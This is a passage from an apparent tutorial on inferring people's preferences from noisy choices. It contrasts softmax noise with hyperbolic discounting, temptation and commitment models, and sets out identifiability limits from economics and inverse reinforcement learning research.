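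At α = 0.1 Carol, the noise-only agent, takes the naive path with probability 0.084 each day, regardless of what she did the day before. A discounter whose utilities and k fit the path takes it every day. Suppose the onlooker starts with even odds between noise and discounting, and allows a wide enough range of utilities and k that only 3% of his prior on discounters fits the path.

- After one naive path, the comparison is 0.084 against 0.03, or about 3 to 1 for noise.
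- After two, it is 0.084² = 0.0071 against 0.03, or about 4 to 1 for discounting.
- After three, it is 0.084³ = 0.0006 against 0.03, or about 50 to 1 for discounting.

The probability under discounting stays at 3% over repeated walks because the first walk rules out every discounter who would take a different path, and the rest take the same path every time. More walks are needed to distinguish noise from discounting on the sophisticated path. Carol takes that path 39% of the time, so if the probability under discounting is again 3%, it takes eight walks for the odds to reach 50 to 1 in favour of discounting.

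This depends on her errors being independent, and people's errors often aren't. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* gives the example of someone who has three routes to work and takes a slower one four days in a row. If an observer knows that she only wants to get to the office, softmax still predicts that she will most likely take the fastest route on day five, whereas most people would expect her to take the slower one again.

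To see what this does to the odds, suppose that Carol repeats yesterday's walk out of habit with probability h and otherwise chooses afresh. The probability of n naive paths in a row is then

0.084 × (h + (1 − h) × 0.084)ⁿ⁻¹

| Chance of repeating yesterday's walk | One naive path | Three | Nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 to 1 for noise | 50 to 1 for discounting | over 100 million to 1 for discounting |
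| 20% | 3 to 1 for noise | 5 to 1 for discounting | 14,000 to 1 for discounting |
| 50% | 3 to 1 for noise | 1.2 to 1 for discounting | 48 to 1 for discounting |
| 100% | 3 to 1 for noise | 3 to 1 for noise | 3 to 1 for noise |

If the walker has a moderate habit of repeating her route, the onlooker needs nine walks to learn what he could otherwise learn from three. If one early mistake fixes her route for good, he learns nothing after the first day.

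The onlooker can do better by looking at how each walk depends on the one before. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki show that sequences of choices can distinguish persistent tastes from other kinds of changing taste when single choices cannot. The onlooker could close the short road for a day. When it reopens, Alice immediately returns to the naive path, while a Carol with h = 50% takes that path only about 4% of the time, because she now has a 50% chance of repeating the detour. The closure wouldn't reveal a habit that works like a rule, such as always turning left at the donut shop, because she would resume it once the road was open.

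### Which way people change their minds

Noise produces errors in both directions. Suppose 100 people like Carol say in advance whether they will have the salad or the donut, and each chooses again at the shop, with α = 0.1 and a gap of 9.8 both times. About 73 choose the salad in advance, and 20 of those switch to the donut. Of the 27 who choose the donut in advance, 20 switch to the salad. Discounters like Alice all choose the salad in advance and then switch to the donut.

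Switching rates are misleading here, so the comparison should use the number of people who switch each way. Among Carol's 100, 73% of the donut planners change their minds, but only 27% of the salad planners do. An observer who follows only the salad planners will see only switches to the donut, even if noise causes all of them.

Noise can also produce switches mostly in one direction if it is stronger near the shop, as Lerner's model allows. Suppose people plan with α = 0.3 and then choose completely at random once they can smell the donuts. Of 100 people, 95 plan to have the salad and about 47 of them switch, while only two or three switch the other way. That looks very much like temptation, although noise still can't make more than half of the 100 eat the donut.

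Changing tastes are harder to rule out. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), about 50% of people chose a healthy snack a week in advance, but only 20% did when they unexpectedly got to choose again. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, reproduce these figures in an example where people's preferences are consistent over time. On 20% of days a person feels gorged and prefers the healthy snack by 5 units of utility, and on the other 80% she prefers the unhealthy one by 1.

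If she doesn't know in advance how she will feel, the healthy snack is the better choice, because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. Suppose 38% of people are in this position and the other 62% already know how they will feel. In advance, 50% of people choose the healthy snack: everyone in the first group and a fifth of the second. On the day, only the 20% who feel gorged choose it. About 30% of people have switched to the unhealthy snack and none have switched the other way, even though nobody was tempted.

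Strack and Taubinsky propose asking people how much money they would give up to get the snack they prefer. A consistent person's price in advance should equal the average of her prices on the day. Suppose she would pay $1 a week ahead to get the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, there is a 20% chance that she would pay $5 for the healthy snack and an 80% chance that she would pay $1 for the unhealthy one. Counting payments for the unhealthy snack as negative, her average price for the healthy one has fallen to 20 cents. Changing tastes can't explain this shift towards the unhealthy snack.

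This also deals with ordinary noise, as long as people overstate their prices as often as they understate them. It works only if hunger doesn't change what the money is worth to her, which is most plausible when the sums are small and she receives or pays them at a fixed later date.

### Moving both rewards further off

The classic test for hyperbolic discounting is to delay both rewards by the same amount and see whether the person's choice reverses. Noise weakens this test. The table gives the chance that a person chooses $100 over $110 a day later, with α = 0.2 per dollar.

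| | $100 now or $110 tomorrow | $100 in 15 days or $110 in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 12% | 12% |
| Exponential, δ = 0.83 per day | 84% | 53% |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 per day | 84% | 44% |

Only the hyperbolic discounter switches from usually taking the $100 to usually waiting, but she still takes it 44% of the time, which is close to an even split. At 15 days the two sums are worth about $25 and $26 to her, so noise makes her choice nearly random. Moving the rewards further away makes the difference in value even smaller. An observer would need several hundred choices to be reasonably sure that she takes the $100 less than half the time.

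Data from groups can show a reversal that no individual makes. The lecture slides *Time Preferences* describe thirsty people choosing between some juice now and twice as much in five minutes. When offered this choice, 60% took the smaller amount, but only 30% did when both options were delayed by another 20 minutes. A mixture of exponential discounters could produce the same figures if 60% of the group discounted so steeply that any drink 20 minutes away was worth almost nothing to them, and the other 40% were patient enough to wait for the larger amount in both cases. The steep discounters would all take the juice now, but would choose at random between the two delayed drinks, so half of them would pick the smaller one. Such steep discounting is hard to believe, but a milder mixture would still exaggerate the reversal, so a test for reversals needs repeated choices by the same person.

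Even then, in He and colleagues' model, an exponential discounter whose patience varies from one occasion to the next can reverse her usual choice. Her reversals go in the same direction as those under hyperbolic discounting. He and colleagues searched a large range of settings. In 0.73% of tests, the usual choice switched to the later reward as both rewards moved further into the future, and the opposite switch never occurred.

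Hyperbolic choices may also be a kind of error themselves. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, found that people whose choices were more hyperbolic were also more inconsistent and less sure of their answers. Nearly the same pattern appeared in tasks that required similar calculations but involved no delay. Enke and Graeber (2021), in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, had linked such uncertainty to hyperbolic choices even when neither payment was immediate. These errors push answers in a particular direction, so they are not softmax noise. An experimenter who finds a reversal with sums of money should therefore repeat the task with the same sums but no delay before attributing the reversal to impatience.

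### Raising the stakes

In softmax, multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying α by ten, so Carol's 8.4% chance of taking the naive path falls below 0.01%. Alice's preferences stay the same, since ten times 1.67 is still more than ten times 1.50. If she also makes errors, with α = 1, those errors are the only reason she sometimes gets past the donuts, and higher stakes make them rarer. Beside the shop, she gives in 54% of the time at the original stakes, 84% at ten times the stakes and almost always at a hundred times.

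Higher stakes also make the delay test more discriminating. When the choice is between $1,000 and $1,100 and the smaller sum is 15 days away, the hyperbolic discounter takes it only 8% of the time, down from 44%, while the exponential discounter takes it 75% of the time. When the $5 and $10 in the earlier example become $50 and $100, the person with varying patience stops reversing. She waits 45% of the time whether the smaller sum is immediate or a month away, because noise no longer affects her choices on impatient days.

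Whether slips fade as the stakes rise depends on the form of the noise. *Heterogeneity and Parsimony in Intertemporal Choice* (Regenwetter, Cavagnaro and colleagues, 2018) describes two common alternatives to softmax. In a "tremble" model, a person picks the option she likes less at a fixed rate, which can differ for each pair of options and need not depend on how much she stands to lose. In a version of Luce's rule that uses the utilities themselves as weights, she has a 75% chance of choosing the better option whether the two are worth 3 and 1 or 300 and 100. Slips that persist at higher stakes are therefore evidence against softmax noise, but not against every kind of noise.

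A discounter's lapses can also fade as payoffs grow, because people tend to be more patient with larger sums (the magnitude effect). Both walks in the restaurant problem required a k above about 0.87. If larger payoffs reduced Alice's k from 1 to 0.8, she would walk past the shop, and an observer might wrongly conclude that her earlier lapses were noise. Using money adds another complication, because ten times the money usually provides less than ten times the utility.

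It would help to measure the noise separately, for example by offering $10 now or $7.50 now, where the smaller sum is worse under any discount curve. But this probably underestimates the noise in other choices. For someone who halves value each month, as He and colleagues point out, $10 now is worth $2.50 more than $15 in a month, which is also the difference between $10 now and $7.50 now. Softmax with α = 1 therefore predicts an error rate of 7.6% in both cases, but people choose a plainly worse option much less often than that.

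### Paying to remove an option

Whether someone pays to precommit isn't enough to separate noise from discounting. Carol will pay if she foresees her slips, but Alice won't because she doesn't expect to give in. Better evidence comes from how the price someone will pay changes with distance from the temptation.

Suppose the long road and Donut South are both closed, so everyone has to pass Donut North, and someone offers to shut Donut North if the walker gives up some utility immediately. Carol will give up as much as 2.7, her average loss from slips at α = 0.1. Beth is certain that she would go in if it stayed open, so she will give up at most the value of the vegetarian meal minus the value of the donut, as she values both from where she is standing.

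| Steps before the turning into Donut North | Carol's highest price | Beth's highest price |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.7 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 2.7 | −0.17 |

Closing the shop is worth the same to Carol wherever she is. Its value to Beth rises as she gets closer to lunch, peaks three or four steps from the turning, and falls below zero at the turning, where she would give up 0.17 to keep the shop open.

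The size of these prices depends on the utilities. If Beth is noisy too, each of her prices shrinks in proportion to her chance of going in, but the last one stays negative, so the sign still changes. If Carol discounted exponentially, her price would be highest at the door and lower further away, but always positive. The offer is therefore most informative when made right beside the shop.

The offer has to come before Carol misjudges how much she will enjoy the donut. If it comes later, she will misjudge the offer as well and turn it down, just as Beth would.

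### Paying to avoid the effort of resisting

A person may also pay to remove an option that she would never choose. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, consider someone who prefers a vegetarian dish in the morning and craves a hamburger at lunchtime. She can resist the hamburger if it is on the menu, but resisting is unpleasant. They give a menu A the value

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

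Here u is the utility of an option when nothing else is available, and v measures how tempting it is. At lunch she chooses the option with the highest u + v. Self-control reduces her utility by the v of the most tempting option minus the v of the one she chooses.

Suppose that salad has u = 10 and v = 0, and a donut has u = 0 and v = 6. With both on the menu, u + v is 10 for salad and 6 for the donut, so she eats the salad. The menu is worth 10 − 6 = 4 to her, while a menu with only salad is worth 10. She would sacrifice up to 6 units of utility to have the donut removed, even though she would not have eaten it. If the donut's v were 15, she would eat it, the menu would be worth 0, and she would sacrifice up to 10 units to have it removed.

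In this account, her preferences are the same in the morning and at lunch, and they include a dislike of being near donuts that she has to refuse. When v is much larger than u, resisting is too hard and she behaves like a sophisticated discounter who always gives in. In *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (2002), Gul and Pesendorfer argue that a time-consistent model of this kind also explains the preference reversals that led economists to propose time inconsistency, so a reversal in the delay test doesn't rule out this account.

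In one test, a person shows self-control if they rank a menu with only salad above a menu with salad and a donut, and rank both above a menu with only a donut. Carol ranks the menus in this order, valuing them at 9.8, 7.1 and 0, because she foresees that she will sometimes pick the donut by mistake. The ranking alone therefore can't distinguish a person who resists temptation from one who just sometimes chooses by mistake.

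A second temptation could separate noise from discounting. If a cake shop opened next to Donut North, with cakes exactly as good and as tempting as the donuts, Carol's chance of a slip would rise to 43%, as with the two identical doors, and she would pay about 1.5 to close either shop. Beth wouldn't pay, since she would go to the shop that stayed open. In Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, closing one shop is also worth nothing, because only the most tempting option matters. Their axioms rule out temptation that accumulates as options multiply, but Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that real temptation might do so, and someone tempted in that way would pay to close a shop, as Carol would.

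### Paying because one might give in

Dekel and Lipman (2012), in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, study a person who makes no effort to resist but doesn't know how strong the temptation will be. They call this the random Strotz model. At lunch she chooses whatever her ranking at that moment, w, puts first, and μ(w) is the probability of each such ranking. In the morning she values a menu by what she expects to end up eating:

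V(A) = sum over w of μ(w) × u(the option in A that w ranks highest)

If w ranks several options equally, she takes the one with the highest u. When the possible rankings form a continuum, an integral replaces the sum.

This person can have the same morning preferences as the one who resists. Suppose she ranks options at lunchtime by v + a × u, where a is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the numbers are the same as in the last example. Salad then scores 10a and the donut scores 6, so she eats the salad only when a is above 0.6, which happens on 40% of days. The menu with both is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 to her, and the menu with only salad is worth 10. She will therefore pay up to 6 to remove the donut, the same amount as the person who always resists it.

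Dekel and Lipman prove that for any preferences over menus that Gul and Pesendorfer's model produces, some random Strotz model produces the same preferences. An observer therefore can't tell the two people apart by offering them commitment in the morning, at any price. The observer has to leave both options on the menu and see what they eat. The person in Gul and Pesendorfer's model never eats the donut, while the random Strotz person eats it on 60% of days.

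He can then compare her price with her expected loss, which is her chance of giving in times what she loses if she does. If she indulges at random, both are 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she always resists, her expected loss is 0 but her price is still 6. Dekel and Lipman show that if the two models lead to the same choices at lunch and agree about which single meals are better, the model with costs of resisting implies a stronger desire for commitment. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices*, used this combination of menu preferences and later choices in a laboratory experiment.

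The comparison only works if people predict their own behaviour correctly, and Strack and Taubinsky note that such methods implicitly assume this. Someone who expects to give in every day but does so half the time will pay more for commitment than she actually loses on average by giving in, and an observer will mistake her pessimism for the effort of resisting temptation.

Carol's price of 2.7 also exactly equals her expected loss. For simple menus like these, her foreseen slips are a special case of random indulgence, so other tests have to separate the two. If all payoffs, including temptation, increase tenfold, the randomly indulgent person eats the donut as often as before, but Carol hardly ever eats it. Carol also makes mistakes when choosing between options that tempt nobody, such as two trains home.

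The table shows what each explanation implies in its simplest form, for one person with stable tastes and independent errors.

| Test | Softmax noise | Naive discounter | Sophisticated discounter | Cost of resisting | Random indulgence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the situation | Slips on some days | Gives in every day | Takes the detour every day | Same choice every day | Gives in on some days |
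| Compare plans with later choices | As many changes each way | Changes towards the near reward | Changes towards the near reward, which she foresees | Changes, if any, towards the tempting option | Changes towards the tempting option |
| Delay both rewards equally | Usual choice stays the same | Usual choice can reverse | Usual choice can reverse | No delay in the 2001 formula | No delay in the formula |
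| Multiply all payoffs | Slips fade | Still gives in | Still takes the detour | Same choice | Gives in as often |
| Offer to close the shop in advance | Pays her expected loss if she foresees slips | Pays nothing | Pays | Pays even if she would resist | Pays her expected loss |
| Make the offer at the shop door | Pays the same | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | No separate prediction | No separate prediction |
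| Offer to close one of two equally tempting shops | Pays if she foresees slips | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | Pays only if the shops tempt her on different days |

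## What behaviour cannot settle, even with unlimited data

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would fix it uniquely. Several quantities in joint inference aren't identifiable from choices alone. Watching more choices reduces the uncertainty that comes from chance, but the onlooker's answer will always depend partly on what he assumed at the start.

### Careless or indifferent?

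Choice probabilities cannot reveal the scale of a person's utilities separately from α, because softmax uses utilities only after multiplying them by α. Suppose we double all her utilities and halve her α. At her last choice, the products are the same as before, and so are the probabilities. One choice earlier, she expects to choose later as before, but the outcomes are worth twice as much. Her expected utilities therefore double, and the halved α cancels this. The same argument applies to each earlier choice, so none of the probabilities change. This holds for any k and for both naive and sophisticated discounters, because the discount weights don't depend on the size of the utilities.

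Carol, with α = 0.1, a vegetarian meal worth 10 and a loss of 0.1 per step, therefore walks exactly like someone with α = 0.05, a meal worth 20 and a loss of 0.2 per step. We can infer the product of α and her utilities from her walks, but neither one separately, so we can't tell whether she is careless and cares a lot about lunch or is careful and hardly cares.

Suppose a customer orders salad 73% of the time and donuts otherwise, which means α times the utility gap is 1. The onlooker believes the gap is either 1 or 10 and α is either 0.1 or 1. Unlimited data leaves him with two combinations: a gap of 1 with α = 1, or a gap of 10 with α = 0.1. If he began 90% sure of the larger gap and considered both values of α equally likely, he ends up 90% sure that α is 0.1. More data won't change this, because his choice between the two combinations depends only on his prior about her utilities.

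This is often harmless, since doubling every utility leaves the person's ranking of the options unchanged. It matters when we want to know how noisy her choices are, or whether they are noisier than her neighbour's. Knowing the size of one utility solves the problem. In the textbook's job example, the onlooker knew that working lowered utility by exactly 1, so he could measure α against that. Economists usually fix the noise instead. Liu and Lin (2026), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions*, set the scale of the random shocks to one, which amounts to α = 1, so they measure utilities in units of noise.

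### Two gym-goers who behave identically

Adding the same amount to the value of every option in a state also leaves softmax choice probabilities unchanged. Skalse and Abate work out what this prevents an observer from learning about a hyperbolic discounter. They assume the observer knows her exact choice probabilities in every state, the environment, her α and her discount function, and has to infer only her rewards, the machine-learning term for utilities.

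The "Boltzmann-naive" and "Boltzmann-sophisticated" agents calculate the value of each action as an error-free naive or sophisticated discounter would, then choose by softmax. Unlike the agents of Evans and colleagues, they do not foresee their own errors.

In the earlier gym example, with k = 1, the plan to buy a membership and exercise is worth 1 at the desk, but exercising is worth −1 once inside the gym. If α = 1, the Boltzmann-naive agent buys the membership 73% of the time and, once inside, exercises 27% of the time. The Boltzmann-sophisticated agent expects to go home without exercising, so buying is worth −1 to her and she buys only 27% of the time. Once inside, she also exercises 27% of the time, although she expected not to.

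Even with unlimited data, an observer learns only how often she buys and how often she exercises once inside. The observer has to infer five rewards from these two frequencies, and very different people can produce the same frequencies.

| Reward for | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 19 |
| Going home from the desk | 0 | 0 |
| Exercising | −16 | −56 |
| Enjoying the benefits, one step later | 30 | 30 |
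| Going home from the gym | 0 | −40 |

At the desk, the second person values buying and exercising at 19 − 56/2 + 30/3 = 1, and buying and then going home at 19 − 40/2 = −1. In the gym, she values exercising at −41 and going home at −40, so she prefers going home by 1. The first person has the same two values at the desk and also prefers going home by 1 in the gym, so the two behave identically, whether both are naive or both are sophisticated. Without discounting, though, the first person gains 13 in total by buying and exercising, while the second loses 7 and should have gone straight home.

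To get the second person's rewards, I added 20 to the reward for buying and subtracted 40 from the reward for each action she can take in the gym.

At the desk these changes cancel, because at k = 1 a reward one step away has half its weight. In the gym, the 40 is subtracted from both options, so the choice between them stays the same.

Skalse and Abate call a change of this kind potential shaping. Two reward functions differ by naive potential shaping if, in each state, a naive discounter's values for all the actions differ by the same amount:

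Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, and the potential Φ(s) can be any number in each state. In the example, Φ is 0 at the desk and 40 in the gym. Sophisticated potential shaping is defined the same way but uses a sophisticated discounter's values. Skalse and Abate prove that a Boltzmann-naive agent's behaviour determines her rewards only up to naive potential shaping, and that a Boltzmann-sophisticated agent's behaviour determines hers only up to sophisticated potential shaping. This leaves one number per state that the observer can never learn.

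The two kinds of shaping differ because the two kinds of agent expect different futures. Suppose that, for the first person, the later benefit of exercise rises by 12 and the immediate reward for exercising falls by 6. In the gym, these changes cancel. At the desk, a naive discounter who plans to exercise values the changes at 12/3 − 6/2 = 1, so the reward for buying has to fall by 1 to keep her behaviour the same. A sophisticated discounter expects to go home, so her reward for buying needs no adjustment.

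### Advice for someone who discounts differently

An observer who wants to help the gym-goer may need to know what would be best for her if she didn't discount hyperbolically. Two of Skalse and Abate's theorems concern this change of discount function.

In Theorem 8, the person has one discount function and the observer wants to use her inferred rewards with another. Unless the two functions agree at every delay that can occur, there is an environment where, whatever her true rewards are, some other rewards fit her behaviour perfectly but lead to different behaviour under the second function than the true rewards would.

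Theorem 9 shows that the same ambiguity arises in nearly all environments. It requires only that the person's actions affect her chance of reaching some state before the end, and that the two discount functions differ in d(1)/d(0), the weight of a reward one step away relative to an immediate one. This ratio is 1/(1 + k) for a hyperbolic discounter and 1 for someone who doesn't discount. So for any k above 0, watching a hyperbolic discounter in almost any single environment doesn't determine what would be best for her without discounting.

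The gym example shows why this ratio matters. Gaining 20 now and losing 40 one step later cancel only for someone who gives the next step half weight. Someone who doesn't discount is left with a loss of 20. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 and an exponential discounter with δ = 0.5 both give the next step half weight, so they have the same ratio and Theorem 9 doesn't apply to them. Their weights two steps ahead differ (1/3 and 1/4), so Theorem 8 applies.

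Both theorems assume that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, since hyperbolic weights add up to infinity over an endless future. They also assume that the observer knows how the person discounts. In joint inference he has to infer this too, which makes the results more worrying. They are less worrying in that he sees her in only one environment and any step may carry any reward, even an implausible one such as 19 units of pleasure from paying for a gym membership. If the observer assumes that going home is equally good from the desk and from the gym, he can rule out the second person.

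### A donut-lover who walks like Alice

Economists use much the same softmax model, called dynamic discrete choice, to study decisions such as whether to repair a machine or move to another city. John Rust showed in 1994 that the discount factor in these models can't be identified without further restrictions, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar examined in 2002 how much the choices leave undetermined. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, extend this work to sophisticated people with Laibson's quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Once the utility of one reference action is set to zero, then for any β and δ and any choice probabilities, exactly one set of utilities produces those probabilities.

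The proof works backwards from the last period, where there is no future and the utilities can be inferred directly from the choices. One period earlier, the log odds of choosing one action over another equal the difference in immediate utility plus the discounted difference in future value. Suppose the log odds are 1 and the first action leads to a future worth 4 more. If the person gives the next period a weight of 0.5, the difference in immediate utility must be −1. If the weight is 0.9, it must be −2.6, and if she ignores the future, it must be 1. Each of these combinations of weight and utility fits the choices perfectly, and the same adjustment is possible at every earlier period.

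The walk to lunch has the same problem. Suppose Alice has k = 1 and the same meals as before, but a noise parameter of α = 10. She heads north on 99.8% of days, takes the short road on 90% of the days she reaches the fork, and turns into Donut North on 84% of the days she passes it.

A woman who doesn't discount, has α = 1 and foresees her slips can make all three choices with the same probabilities as Alice. She does so if each step lowers her utility by 0.39 and she values a meal at Donut North 0.89 more than the vegetarian meal, and a meal at Donut South 6.1 less. We couldn't tell the two women apart from any number of walks on this map, although Alice would prefer the vegetarian meal if she didn't discount, and this woman prefers the meal at Donut North.

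The onlooker needs a fact about the shops, such as that both branches sell equally good donuts. If they do, a non-discounter who matches Alice's behaviour at the fork and beside Donut North would head north on only 29% of days. Alice heads north almost every day, so once he knows this fact he can reject the explanation that she doesn't discount.

### What has to stay the same

Economists call this kind of assumption an exclusion restriction. Under it, some change affects what the future is worth but leaves a current utility alone. Suppose someone can accept a treat or get nothing, and would enjoy the treat equally whenever it came. Her log odds of accepting are αu/(1 + kd), where u is the treat's utility. If she accepts 88% of the time when the treat is immediate and 73% when it is a day away, her log odds are 2 and 1, so k must be 1.

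An exponential discounter with δ = 0.5 would give the same two figures. At a delay of two days, the hyperbolic discounter accepts 66% of the time and the exponential discounter 62%, so telling the two curves apart requires a third delay. All of this assumes the treat is equally good each day, because someone who expected to enjoy it less tomorrow could produce the same figures without discounting.

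Abbring and Daljord (2018) show in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that, for an exponential discounter, each exclusion restriction gives an equation whose only unknown is the discount factor. The equation can have several solutions, but only finitely many. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting has two unknowns, β and δ, and Abbring and colleagues show that two restrictions usually leave a finite number of possible pairs.

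Their example of a natural restriction comes from margarine purchases. The price of a rival brand doesn't affect how much a household likes the brand it buys today, but it helps predict future prices. If buying a brand makes the household more attached to it, a household that looks ahead should take those future prices into account.

Even with data on a million people, β and δ are hard to measure separately. Abbring and colleagues simulated that many people over three periods with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, and repeated this 100 times. The estimates of β and δ varied widely, but their product stayed close to 0.4. The product is the weight on the next period, and it affects every choice about the future. A person with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.8 also gives the next period a weight of 0.4, but gives the period after that a weight of 0.32, compared with 0.2 for the simulated people. Abbring and colleagues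 suggest that economists instead look for preference reversals and for people's willingness to restrict their own future choices.

### A proof that covered nothing

Economists had already used exclusion restrictions to measure present bias. In *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, Fang and Wang studied women's decisions about mammograms and reported evidence of both present bias and naivety. In the version published in 2015, they claimed that enough exclusion restrictions would identify β, δ and the person's belief about her own future β for "almost all" data the model could generate.

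Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, showed that this claim was empty. The argument relied on having more equations than unknowns, but a model with that property can usually generate only a thin slice of all conceivable data. Fang and Wang's definition of "almost all" excluded slices that thin, and so excluded all the data the claim was supposed to cover.

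Abbring and Daljord illustrate this with three measurements, each equal to the sum of the same two unknown numbers. There are three equations and two unknowns, but only the sum can be determined. Both numbers would still count as identified under Fang and Wang's definition. An onlooker who watches Alice on more and more maps should therefore not assume that he can infer everything once he has more equations than unknowns, because some of the equations may repeat what he already knows.

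The correction doesn't show that Fang and Wang's estimates are wrong. Abbring and colleagues think the model may well be identifiable, but the published proof doesn't establish it.

### Watching choices change over time

Another approach is to assume that utilities stay constant while the time left to enjoy the consequences runs out. If a person's choices in the same situation change from one date to the next, the change must then come from the value of the future.

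Tsubota's *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2021) uses such changes to identify β, δ and the utilities of a sophisticated person, provided that some pairs of actions have equal utility. He assumes sophistication because a person's degree of naivety depends on what she expects to choose later, which choice data don't record. Wang, Weiergraeber and Xiao's *Identification of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2023) identifies the discounting of both naive and sophisticated people when utilities are constant and one available action permanently ends the problem.

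Liu and Lin need less information about the future but consider only exponential discounting. In their example, a firm decides at each date whether to repair a machine, which is either in good condition or worn. When the machine is in good condition, the firm repairs it with probability 25.2% at the first date, 27.2% at the second and 33.6% at the third. The immediate payoff from a repair is constant, so it drops out when we compare two dates. One comparison gives only the product of the discount factor and an unknown change in the value of the future, so with two dates any discount factor between 0 and 1 would fit. The third date allows a second comparison, which adds the equation needed to solve for the discount factor of 0.80.

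This again requires a lot of data. In one of Liu and Lin's harder simulations, the typical 95% confidence set was still 0.74 wide with a million histories, out of a searched range of 0.96. They also simulated people with present bias and compared a model that estimated present bias with one that ignored it. With a million histories, estimating present bias reduced the average bias in the estimated long-run discount factor from 0.049 to 0.034, but it also made the estimates more scattered, so the typical error rose from 0.083 to 0.109.

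*Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) instead identifies the discount factor by assuming restrictions on the shape of the payoff function.

### Waiting for a good day

Constant utilities are not enough to identify present bias when the observer sees only the day on which someone finishes a job. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, consider a person whose net benefit from doing the job is drawn each day from the same distribution, which the observer doesn't know. They prove that her chance of doing the job, if she hasn't done it yet, never falls as the deadline approaches. They also prove that for any such pattern and any β and δ, some distribution of benefits reproduces the pattern exactly, whether she is sophisticated or fully naive.

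In a two-day example, the job has a 50% chance each day of being worth −1, a 40% chance of being worth 1, and a 10% chance of being worth much more because she is in the right mood.

- For a person who doesn't discount, let a very good day be worth 10. On the last day, she does the job whenever it is worth more than 0, which is 50% of the time. The day before, waiting is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.4, so she does the job only on a very good day, 10% of the time.
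- For a person who gives tomorrow half weight, let a very good day be worth 20. The day before the deadline, waiting is worth half of 0.4 + 2, or 1.2, so she also does the job 10% of the time, and 50% of the time on the last day.

We can't tell from their finishing dates who is more patient. If an onlooker learned that a very good day was worth 10 to the second person too, he could rule out a weight of one half for her, because anyone who turns down a benefit of 1 must then give tomorrow a weight of at least 1/1.4, or about 0.71. He would still have only a range of possible weights for her.

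In the textbook's job problem, the long wait was strong evidence of discounting partly because the job was equally unpleasant every day. If the job could be much more pleasant on some days than others, a patient person would also have a good reason to wait, and the same wait would be much weaker evidence of discounting.

### When the way of planning is unknown too

So far we have assumed the onlooker knows that the person discounts in some standard way and makes softmax errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns rewards into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, at least one planner connects them, because a planner can ignore the rewards and always produce that behaviour. Without assumptions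 about the planner, the onlooker therefore cannot rule out any preferences by watching Alice walk, on this map or any other.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the rewards together. Three absurd explanations of Alice then do very well:

- She wants nothing and just follows her route.
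- She looks only one step ahead, and every step she takes is exactly what she wants.
- She looks only one step ahead, hates every step she takes, and always picks what she hates most.

Each of these takes hardly more code than a description of Alice's behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter than that, because running the planner on the rewards has to reproduce the behaviour. A sensible explanation, in which Alice likes salad but is prone to temptation, also has to specify her tastes and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is therefore longer, partly because describing a bias exactly takes a lot of detail and because people often disagree about what is rational.

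The argument about reversed preferences is more secure. If we reverse both the correct planner and the correct rewards, Alice has the opposite tastes and acts against them. Her behaviour is the same and the description is hardly any longer, so we can't use simplicity to tell what she wants from its exact opposite.

As with the problem of scale, softmax behaviour depends only on the product of α and the utilities, so multiplying both by −1 changes nothing. Carol, who likes salad and has α = 0.1, behaves exactly like someone who dislikes salad and has α = −0.1, meaning they tend to choose what they like least. Joint inference excludes this second person because its prior allows only non-negative values of α.

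One weakness in the argument is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation of Alice took a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what "reasonable" means.

Armstrong and Mindermann also see "no reason for despair". If an observer makes some assumptions about how people plan and what they want, enough data may settle the rest. They call these assumptions normative because they include a view of what counts as approximately rational. They conclude that people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Asking Alice what she wants doesn't remove the need for these assumptions, since her answer is more behaviour, and the observer has to assume something about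 how her answers relate to her wishes.

Evans and colleagues' model contains many such assumptions, and some are easier to doubt than others. An observer can test hyperbolic discounting against other discount curves by offering the same treat at several delays, if he assumes the treat is equally good each time. No choice Alice could make would show that α is positive, but hardly anyone would seriously suggest that it is negative, which would mean she tends to choose the meals she likes least.

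## What people do when they are offered commitment

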